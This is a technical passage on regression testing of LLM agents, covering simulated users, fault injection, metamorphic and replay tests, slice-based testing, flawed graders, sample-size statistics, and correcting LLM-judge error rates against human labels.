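### Simulated users

Customer support takes several messages, so a test needs someone to play the customer. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 for this. GPT-4 gets a name, a request and some preferences in an instruction that the agent can't see. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls.

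The benchmark's database check is fair only if the instruction leads to exactly one correct result. If the instruction doesn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer may choose different cards in different trials, and an agent that does everything right will fail some of them. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran an agent on a draft instruction and read the transcript, then revised the instruction. They then ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with few or no successes.

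Later versions made the conversations harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the simulated customer tools too, which limits what it can do and see, and used code to assemble tasks from small parts. Sierra, the company behind the series, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026 with noisy voice calls and a banking domain of 698 documents. The best model at the time completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when given the exact documents it needed, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty.

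*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent build a customer support agent. It then tests that agent with simulated customers the builder has never seen, so the builder can't tune the agent to their conversations. The best builder's agents passed 23.9% of the simulations, while a reference agent written by experts passed 82.2%.

A simulated customer can distort test results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the τ-bench retail agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator along with its agent could therefore credit the agent with a gain that came from the simulator.

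Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) likewise replaces the simulated customer with people. The agent and the database check stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the user. With people in the United States as customers, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

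The first of these gaps is partly an artefact, because the simulated success rates came from the same five runs used to sort the tasks by difficulty. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs. This doesn't explain the second gap. The agent passed about 68% of all retail tasks with a simulated customer, so new simulated runs of the 60% group would probably have scored slightly higher. But there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

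The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English, at 39.4% versus 50.6%, and the simulated customers were less representative of the AAVE speakers. A suite with a single simulated customer could miss a regression that affects only some real customers.

### Injected faults

A payment timeout may be too rare to appear in a few hundred test runs. Fault injection causes such failures on purpose, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends it for faults that are too rare, timing-dependent or dangerous to wait for in a live system. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) wraps each tool in code that randomly chooses, at every call, whether to run the tool normally, return an error message without running it, or run it and alter the result, for example by cutting off part of the data.

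Gupta tested two kinds of agent on 20 tasks. When roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls failed, the success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points for a simple agent and by 10 for one that also reflected on its mistakes. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance.

With a fixed fault rate per call, tasks with more tool calls are more likely to encounter a fault. At 20% per call, the chance of at least one fault is 20% for a task with one call and 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) for a task with five. An update that makes the agent call more tools will therefore expose it to more faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same random seeds for every system it compares, which prevents any of them from gaining an advantage by chance.

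The choice of faults also matters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 90% of the injected faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, all of which come with an error. The other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty results. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* has a separate test for silent faults, in which a plausible but wrong value replaces the correct one. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on incidents in public servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

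Gupta's wrapper also can't simulate a payment that goes through but whose confirmation is lost, because it returns timeouts without running the tool. An agent that retries after every timeout would do well in this test, but in a real shop it might refund the customer twice.

### Testing relations between outputs

Writing the correct result for every synthetic case is slow. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, instead checks how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. A developer can define the expected relation between the two changes once and apply it to any number of generated cases (*From Untestable to Testable*, 2026).

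For the refund agent, one relation is that rewording a request must not change the final database. Another is that moving the purchase date from 10 days ago to 42 days ago must turn a refund into a refusal. A suite needs both kinds of relation, because an agent that refuses every request satisfies the first.

Gupta applies the idea to agents by comparing outcomes instead of replies. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original task descriptions, and in 141 of 160 after Gupta paraphrased the descriptions and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. The runs cover only 20 tasks, so the size of the drop may not hold for other agents.

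This method also produces many false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked 937 reported violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors. An automatic rewording can change the meaning of a request, for example by turning a refund into an exchange, in which case the result should change too. Comparing databases doesn't solve this, so someone still has to read a sample of the failures.

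### Replaying recorded failures

A failure from production would make a good regression test, but the agent may not repeat it when the team runs the same task again. Chronicle, which Chawla and Koul presented in September 2026, records the agent's run so that developers can replay it. Developers mark each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle saves the input and output at each one. A full replay returns the recorded output at every point and makes no model calls. In a cut-point replay, the developer selects some points to run live with new code, and Chronicle uses the recorded outputs for the rest.

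In one of the benchmark's six failures, the model took a refund amount from the order's ID number. The fix is a cap on refunds. The replay takes the model's mistaken request from the recording, then runs the refund tool live with the new cap, followed by the model's next step. The test passes if the tool blocks the refund. If the tool's output also came from the recording, it would show the unsafe refund whether or not the cap existed.

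For all six failures, cut-point tests correctly failed the original code and passed both the fixed version and a harmless edit of it. Tests that took everything from the recording failed all three versions every time.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests caught 51, and the fully recorded tests caught none. Of the 141 changes that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 affected only details that those tests don't check, such as a status label. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through.

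These results show that the mechanism works, but not how many bugs it would catch in practice. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, fixes and tests together, and used simple deterministic code in place of the language model. Each recording also tests only one input. More importantly, the replay reuses the model's original mistaken request, so it can show that the tool would now block that request, but not whether a new model or prompt would still produce it. To find out, the team has to run the model live, and its output will vary.

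### Testing by slices

A team with a large test suite has to decide how much failure should block a release. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argue in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that single cases are too fine a measure and the overall score is too coarse. They had five GPT-3.5 models classify comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong, so a rule against any new failure would block almost every update. But the overall score didn't show these losses, since at least one correct prediction had become wrong in 87.9% of the cases where accuracy improved.

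The losses were also concentrated in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of a dataset of GitHub discussions but 90% of the regressions. Ma and colleagues therefore propose grouping related cases into slices and failing the test when a slice's score changes by more than a set threshold. For the refund agent, the slices might be late requests, tool failures and partial returns.

Ma and colleagues used labels that came with their data, but many teams have none. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, August 2026) forms slices automatically from logs of the agent's old version. Its search algorithm groups tasks on which the agent behaved similarly, for example in how it moved between reading, editing and testing code, and mostly got the same result. After a change, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each slice and ranks the slices by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them. With 52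 slices, this takes 52 to 208 runs.

They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that the projects' own tests grade, with four changes to a coding agent:

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
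| Prompt: new rules for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Prompt: tool calls instead of text commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the changes raised the overall score while making some slices worse. CASPER's ranking scored 8% to 49% higher than a random order on a measure of how early the worsened slices appear in the list.

Some of these regressions may be noise. Muse and colleagues count a slice as worse if its failure rate rises at all, and in at least half of the slices every task had the same result before the change. If all the tasks in a slice passed before, one chance failure is enough to make the slice "worse". Comparing two runs of the old version would show how often this happens. The reported gains are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 12 configurations for each change, chosen after the results were in.

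Automatic slices may also be harder to act on, because a group of tasks with similar logs may have no obvious name. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, could report that an update had worsened detection of toxic comments about code.

### When the suite is wrong

A flawed test suite can give a capable agent a low score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. After the team fixed the bugs and switched to a less constrained agent harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed, so the grading bugs may account for only part of the 53-point gain.

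Widely used benchmarks have such errors too. When Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, it corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Outside audits had found many of these problems. After such a correction, a team has to rerun the old version of its agent on the corrected tasks before comparing it with a new one.

A grader can also be too lenient. In a March 2026 study, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most had passed the benchmark's automated grader. The maintainers reviewed them as they normally would, without being told whether a person or an AI had written the code.

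METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Before this adjustment, the models scored about 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Even after it, the gap was about 24 points, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the grader. The 68% is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

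The maintainers said they rejected code that had passed because it was of poor quality, damaged other parts of the program, or did not fix the issue at all. The automated grader rarely failed code that maintainers would have accepted. In a small check of changes it had failed, they would have accepted a fix for only one of 27 issues.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. In regression testing, a pass rate can miss changes in quality. According to METR, the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure, so they would also miss a decline.

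### Maintaining the suite

Anthropic guards against bad tasks and graders mainly by regularly reading transcripts, including those of failed trials, to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. It found that maintenance worked best when a dedicated team looked after the testing software and product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks.

Tasks also go out of date. Red Hat advises teams to review the expected tool calls and answers whenever they add a tool, edit a prompt or switch models. If an agent gets new tools every week, Red Hat recommends waiting until the design is stable before writing such tests. Business changes can also make a task outdated. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, the correct answer for a 20-day-old order changes from a refund to a refusal. Until someone updates that task, the suite will fail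 an agent that follows the new policy and pass one that follows the old policy.

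## The statistics of detecting a regression

If a refund agent passed 90% of its trials last week and 85% this week, the latest update may have made it worse, or the difference may be due to chance. The number of trials needed to tell which depends mainly on the size of the drop, but also on how the team picks tasks, when it stops testing, how many metrics it watches and how often the judge is wrong.

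### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the old version passes a trial with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂, and a team runs n independent trials of each. The observed difference in pass rates varies from one experiment to the next, with a standard error of

SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

At the usual 5% significance level, the team reports a change only if the observed difference is larger than 1.96 standard errors. Two identical versions will differ by that much in 5% of comparisons. The team also wants a good chance of detecting a real drop, called the power of the test, and the usual target is 80%. The observed difference varies around the true drop δ, so it clears the threshold 80% of the time if δ lies 0.84 standard errors above it. The true drop therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

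n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

| Fall in pass rate | Independent trials per version |
|---|---|
| 93% to 71% | about 44 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 80% to 77% | about 2,900 |

The fall from 93% to 71% is an example from *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), in which a model provider's unannounced update breaks an agent that routes support tickets. A team would probably notice a fall that large without statistics. Smaller falls quickly become expensive to detect because the number of runs needed scales with 1/δ². Bhardwaj assumes that a complex agent run costs $5 to $15, so testing both versions for the fall from 90% to 85% would cost about $7,000 to $20,000.

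A test that is too small will usually miss the regression. With 44 trials per version, a fall from 90% to 85% produces a significant result only about 11% of the time, so finding no significant change would be very weak evidence that the update is safe. A team that wants stronger evidence should calculate a confidence interval for the drop and check that it excludes the largest drop the team would accept.

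The formula also relies on the normal approximation, which is poor for small samples. If an agent passes 20 trials out of 20, the approximation gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, finds that the approximation usually understates uncertainty badly with fewer than a few hundred data points. A standard correction for small samples raises the 44 trials in the table to about 53.

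### Repeated trials and related tasks

Running the same task again doesn't count as a new independent trial if the team wants to know how the agent performs on customer requests in general. If a suite has 50 tasks and the agent either always passes or always fails each one, running every task five times produces 250 results but no more information than running each task once.

Most agents are less extreme than this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard methods for such data to language models from the social sciences. One of Miller's examples assumes that the probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between trials of the same task is 1/6. With K trials on each of N tasks, the variance of the average score is

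(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / N.

For 50 tasks with five trials each, this variance equals that of about 107 independent trials. Even an unlimited number of trials on those 50 tasks would be equivalent to only 150 independent trials. A team that treated its 250 results as independent would calculate a standard error of 3.2 percentage points instead of the correct 4.8.

Related tasks cause the same problem. If ten tasks are paraphrases of one refund request, an agent that misunderstands the request will probably fail all ten. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats each group of related tasks as the independent unit. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent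 ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that clustered standard errors are still too small when there are few groups.

Variation between tasks matters when a team wants to generalize beyond the tasks it tested. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from an agent's varying answers to the same task, from data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Wang thinks most evaluations should include both, since the specific questions are rarely of interest in themselves. Some regression tasks are an exception. If a shop has five tasks that must never break, repeated trials of those five provide the evidence it needs, but they can't show how the agent handles other requests.

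Published results often leave out data noise. Terminal-Bench 2.0 bases its error margins on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recalculated them from 22,198 trials of 17 models. The published margins separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none were separated once the margins included variation between tasks and between agent harnesses. A team that always uses the same harness can leave out the harness variation, so its margins would be narrower than Messing's.

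### Comparing versions on the same tasks

Running both versions on the same tasks removes much of the noise, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Suppose each version gets one trial per task. Let f be the share of tasks that only the old version passes and g the share that only the new version passes. The drop is δ = f − g, and the number of tasks required is

n = 7.85 × (f + g − δ²) / δ².

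If the fall from 90% to 85% consists of 7% newly failing tasks and 2% newly passing ones, the team needs about 275 tasks instead of 680. If the update breaks 5% of tasks and fixes none, it needs about 150. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed if the two versions' results are unrelated. In that case, f is 13.5%, g is 8.5%, and the formula again gives about 680.

Wang measured the paired variance on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that it is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, or about half the unpaired variance. A team can use this rule of thumb to plan a test before it has any paired results. For an agent with a 90% pass rate, it gives a sample size of about 280 tasks.

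Miller gives a more general formula for K trials of each version on every task:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two versions' success probabilities. The other two terms are the average variance between trials of the same task for each version. More trials reduce these two terms but not ω². In a worked example without trial-to-trial variance, Miller concludes that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, and so recommends at least 1,000 for new evaluations. However, the stated correlation of 0.5 between the two models gives an ω² of 1/12, not the 1/9 used in the example, which lowers the required number to 727.

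A team can also use the formula to decide how to spend a fixed budget. The table gives the smallest drop the team could detect with 80% power, assuming Miller's evenly spread difficulties, for two possible correlations between the versions.

| Runs of each version | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 5 trials each | 15 points | 11 points |
| 250 tasks, 1 trial each | 11 points | 10 points |
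| 50 tasks, unlimited trials | 11 points | 4 points |

If two versions of an agent differ a lot, running 250 different tasks once each detects a regression as well as running 50 tasks an unlimited number of times. If the versions are nearly the same, as after a small prompt edit, extra trials are almost as useful as extra tasks. New tasks take people time to write, while extra trials need only compute, so repeating a small suite can be sensible for routine updates.

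Wang's results support this. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models with about 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired result to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. A drop has to be about 1.4 times as large as these significance thresholds for a test to detect it 80% of the time. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model. Their paired difference on 500 software tasks was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

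Some teams try to reduce noise by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, but Miller advises against this. For example, if a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test, a temperature of zero makes it always pass the questions where that chance was above one half and always fail those where it was below. This removes the variation between trials but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce that variance. Lowering the temperature may also change the score, and customers will still use the agent at its normal temperature.

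### Stopping early

Checking the results after every batch of trials and stopping as soon as they are significant makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance for one. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, an unchanged agent triggers a false alarm about 14% of the time.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks by using a stricter rule. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, compares how likely the results are under two hypotheses. Suppose an agent used to pass 93% of trials and a team wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 71%. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.71 / 0.93 = 0.76, and each failure multiplies it by 0.29 / 0.07 = 4.14. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the team reports a regression when the ratio reaches 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 and clears the agent when it falls to 0.20 / 0.95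 = 0.21.

The test ends if the first two trials fail, which brings the ratio to 17, or if the first six pass, which brings it to 0.20. By Wald's formulas, it takes about nine trials on average, compared with 14 for a fixed-size test of the same hypotheses. Both tests need far fewer trials than the 44 in the earlier table because they treat the old pass rate as known and check only for a fall. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing reduced the number of agent trials by 78%, but any such figure depends on the fixed-size test used for comparison.

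This test distinguishes only between pass rates of 93% and 71%, so it would usually miss a drop to 88%. It also requires independent trials, so the team should draw a new task at random for each one instead of working through the suite by topic.

With a stricter threshold, the team doesn't have to plan when to stop. The likelihood ratio is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on this property to let testers choose their next cases based on earlier results. This would suit a team that saw one failed refund and wanted to test similar cases.

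### Testing many metrics at once

A team that tracks 20 independent metrics at the 5% level has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the agent hasn't changed. Real metrics often overlap, which lowers the figure but doesn't remove the problem. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of LLM judges, examines 22 subsets of its data and notes that it doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. If none of the subsets had a real effect, tests at the 5% level would produce about one significant result on average.

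The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, a 5% level becomes 0.25% for each metric, and detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 1,300 trials instead of about 680. A team can avoid much of this increase by choosing one or two metrics in advance to decide the release and using the others to identify possible problems to investigate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × (its rank / m), and reports that result and all those before it. This is useful for a list of newly failing tasks, where a few false entries do little harm.

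Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used this procedure to compare three OpenAI models on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was significant and the pass rate had moved by at least 20 points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of its questions got reliably worse. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no false changes. This is strong evidence against ordinary sampling noise. But they tested the models one after another over two weeks, so the shuffling can't rule out changes in how the provider served them. Comparing the same model with itself across two different weeks would address that.

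Rankings need the same correction. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks aren't significant after correction.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. An LLM judge adds errors that don't average out as a team collects more transcripts. Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also included variation between judges and prompts. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt were about right with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, the intervals were narrower but still centered on that one judge's results, and they contained the average across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the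 time.

A judge's biases matter less for detecting regressions than for absolute scores. Kaplan argues that they cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. For example, a judge that is always slightly too harsh lowers both scores. But even a judge that treats both versions alike multiplies the true difference between their scores by Youden's J = s + c − 1, where s is its sensitivity and c its specificity.

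For a true hallucination rate h, the observed rate is

q = s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h).

With s = 0.8 and c = 0.9, a rise in the true rate from 5% to 8% appears as a rise from 13.5% to 15.6%. The grader's mistakes shrink the difference from 3 points to 2.1, and its false alarms raise both measured rates and add noise. Detecting the rise therefore takes about 4,400 replies from each version, compared with about 1,060 if the grader made no mistakes.

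The biases don't cancel if the judge is better at grading one version than the other. Suppose the new version's errors are subtler and the judge's sensitivity to them is only 0.5. The observed rate is then

0.5 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 13.2%.

The true rate has risen from 5% to 8%, but the dashboard shows a slight improvement, from 13.5% to 13.2%. The dashboard would show an improvement at any sensitivity below about 0.54. A larger sample would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

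### Correcting the score

If the team knows s and c, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

h = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. In the example, the old version's observed 13.5% becomes (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 5%, which is the true rate. For the new version, the correct sensitivity of 0.5 gives (0.132 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 8%. But if the team reuses the old sensitivity of 0.8, the formula gives 4.6%, so the regression still looks like an improvement.

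People have to label some replies to estimate s and c, and those estimates are uncertain too. Suppose the judge grades n replies, and the human-labelled set contains m₁ replies with hallucinations and m₀ without. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

Var(h) = [q(1 − q)/n + h² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − h)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)².

The 95% confidence interval is h plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments to each estimate that make the interval more reliable for small samples. In their simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the raw judge scores almost never did.

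The interval can still be too wide to be useful. With 2,000 judged replies and 200 labelled ones, split evenly between replies with and without hallucinations, the estimate is 5% plus or minus 8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Nearly all the replies are free of hallucinations, so an error of one point in specificity shifts the estimate by about 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot to decide how many labels of each kind to collect. Here, their rule assigns 164 labels to replies without hallucinations and 36 to replies with them, which narrows the margin to just under 7 points. But if 5% of replies contain hallucinations, finding 36 of them would require reading about 720 randomly chosen replies.

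### How many human labels a judge saves

The same 200 labels would be more useful without the judge. If people labelled 200 random replies and the team counted the errors, the margin would be about 3 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than this. If s and c are equal and the judge can grade an unlimited number of replies, the corrected judge does worse at every error rate unless both are above about 0.85. At an error rate of 5%, both have to be at least about 0.96. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

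Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two kinds of evidence more efficiently. It starts with the human-labelled error rate and adjusts it using the judge:

h = h_L + λ × (q − q_L).

Here h_L is the error rate that people found in the labelled sample, q_L is the share of that sample the judge flagged, and q is the share it flagged overall. If q_L is lower than q, the labelled sample was probably better than average, so the formula raises the estimate. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

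For the refund agent, this makes 200 labels as useful as about 250. The saving is small because the judge is right 89.5% of the time, while the agent avoids hallucinating in 95% of its replies. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. This limit is most relevant to a mature agent that rarely makes mistakes, since its judge may well make more.

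Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the 1978 formula, because it stays unbiased when the labelled set has a different error rate from the new data, whereas PPI can be wrong. Their argument depends on s and c staying the same. If they do, a team could label replies once and reuse the labels for every version.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from a multiple-choice benchmark, but a judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate labels for each model, the 1978 formula gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead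 as 14.9 points.

These are two unrelated models, and the judge was close to useless on one of them, so sharing labels between successive versions of an agent should usually cause less trouble. But a team can't know that without labels from both versions. Fiedler recommends reporting s, c and J for each version, with a confidence interval for the difference in J. The team shouldn't share labels if that interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero, especially when the versions have similar scores. For regression testing, Fiedler's caution seems worth the inconvenience of labeling both versions, since an update may change the kinds of mistakes an agent makes.

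To detect the rise from 5% to 8% with human grading alone, a team needs about 1,060 fresh labels per version. PPI++ reduces this to about 800 if the judge can grade as many replies as necessary. At three minutes per transcript, labeling both versions would still take 80 hours.

The team can reduce the number of labels further by labelling more of the replies that the judge flagged, where most of the errors are. If about 40% of the labels go to flagged replies, and the team weights the results to match the real proportions, it needs about 530 labels per version. The team still has to choose replies at random within each group. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a PPI-based tool for small samples, warns that the method can fail if a reply's chance of being labelled depends on the label itself. This could happen if the team mostly labelled replies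 that customers had complained about. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another approach that builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output.

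## LLM judges against human labels

To measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, a team needs replies that people have labeled. Researchers have published several large collections of these labels, mostly for the factual consistency of summaries and of answers drawn from documents.

### How people label factual consistency

A label in a hallucination dataset can cover a whole answer, a single sentence or claim, or a span, meaning the exact words that are wrong. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses span labels. Six language models each responded to 2,965 prompts, giving 17,790 responses. The prompts asked them to answer everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describe restaurants and bars from structured data, or summarize news. Paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields marked each hallucinated span, classified it as conflicting with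 the source or having no basis in it, and rated it as evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, a passage puts the best time for ultrasound pictures between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy, but the answer gives 20 to 32.

Two annotators labelled every response independently, and a third review settled large differences. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which spans were hallucinated. About 43% of the responses contain a hallucination. If each annotator flagged that share, they would agree on 51% of responses by chance, so kappa for whole responses would be about 0.83.

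Some cases need a written rule. Niu and colleagues count a detail missing from the source as a hallucination, even if it may be true. They also count cases where a model treats an empty field as "no", which is similar to treating a payment timeout as proof that a refund failed. They add a tag to both kinds so that researchers who use a different definition can exclude them.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) has separate categories for doubtful cases. A "benign" hallucination is not in the source passage but is acceptable to a reader, for example because it is common knowledge. People may disagree about a "questionable" one, and the rest are "unwanted". Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 660 summaries that ten models had written of 66 passages. They first worked alone and then discussed their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, which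 is similar to kappa but allows more than two annotators, was as low as 0 in the first round. After the discussions it was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly unwanted, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third category. Because these later figures were measured after discussion, they can't be compared with the independent agreement in RAGTruth.

Finally, a benchmark needs a rule for turning the labels into a yes or no for each answer. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for two older sets of news summaries. In SummEval, three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. In QAGS-C, three annotators judged each sentence, and a summary passes only if the majority accepted every sentence. If two annotators find a summary flawless and the third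 has a small doubt, it fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

### From word overlap to language models

The oldest automatic checks, such as ROUGE, counted the words an answer shares with a reference. ROUGE can miss a "not" that reverses the meaning, and it penalises correct answers for being long. If the reference is "Canberra" and a model writes "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra", only one of the nine words matches, so precision is 1/9, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.2. Under a common cutoff of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination.

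*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) showed that such errors had distorted research on hallucination detectors. Many of these detectors estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer, and researchers had tested them using ROUGE to decide which answers were wrong. For the paper, three people labeled 200 answers, with a kappa of 0.80. ROUGE caught 96% of the wrong answers, but 60% of the answers it flagged were correct. GPT-4o-mini as a judge caught just as many wrong answers, and only 26% of the answers it flagged were correct. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these error rates may not hold for ordinary answers.

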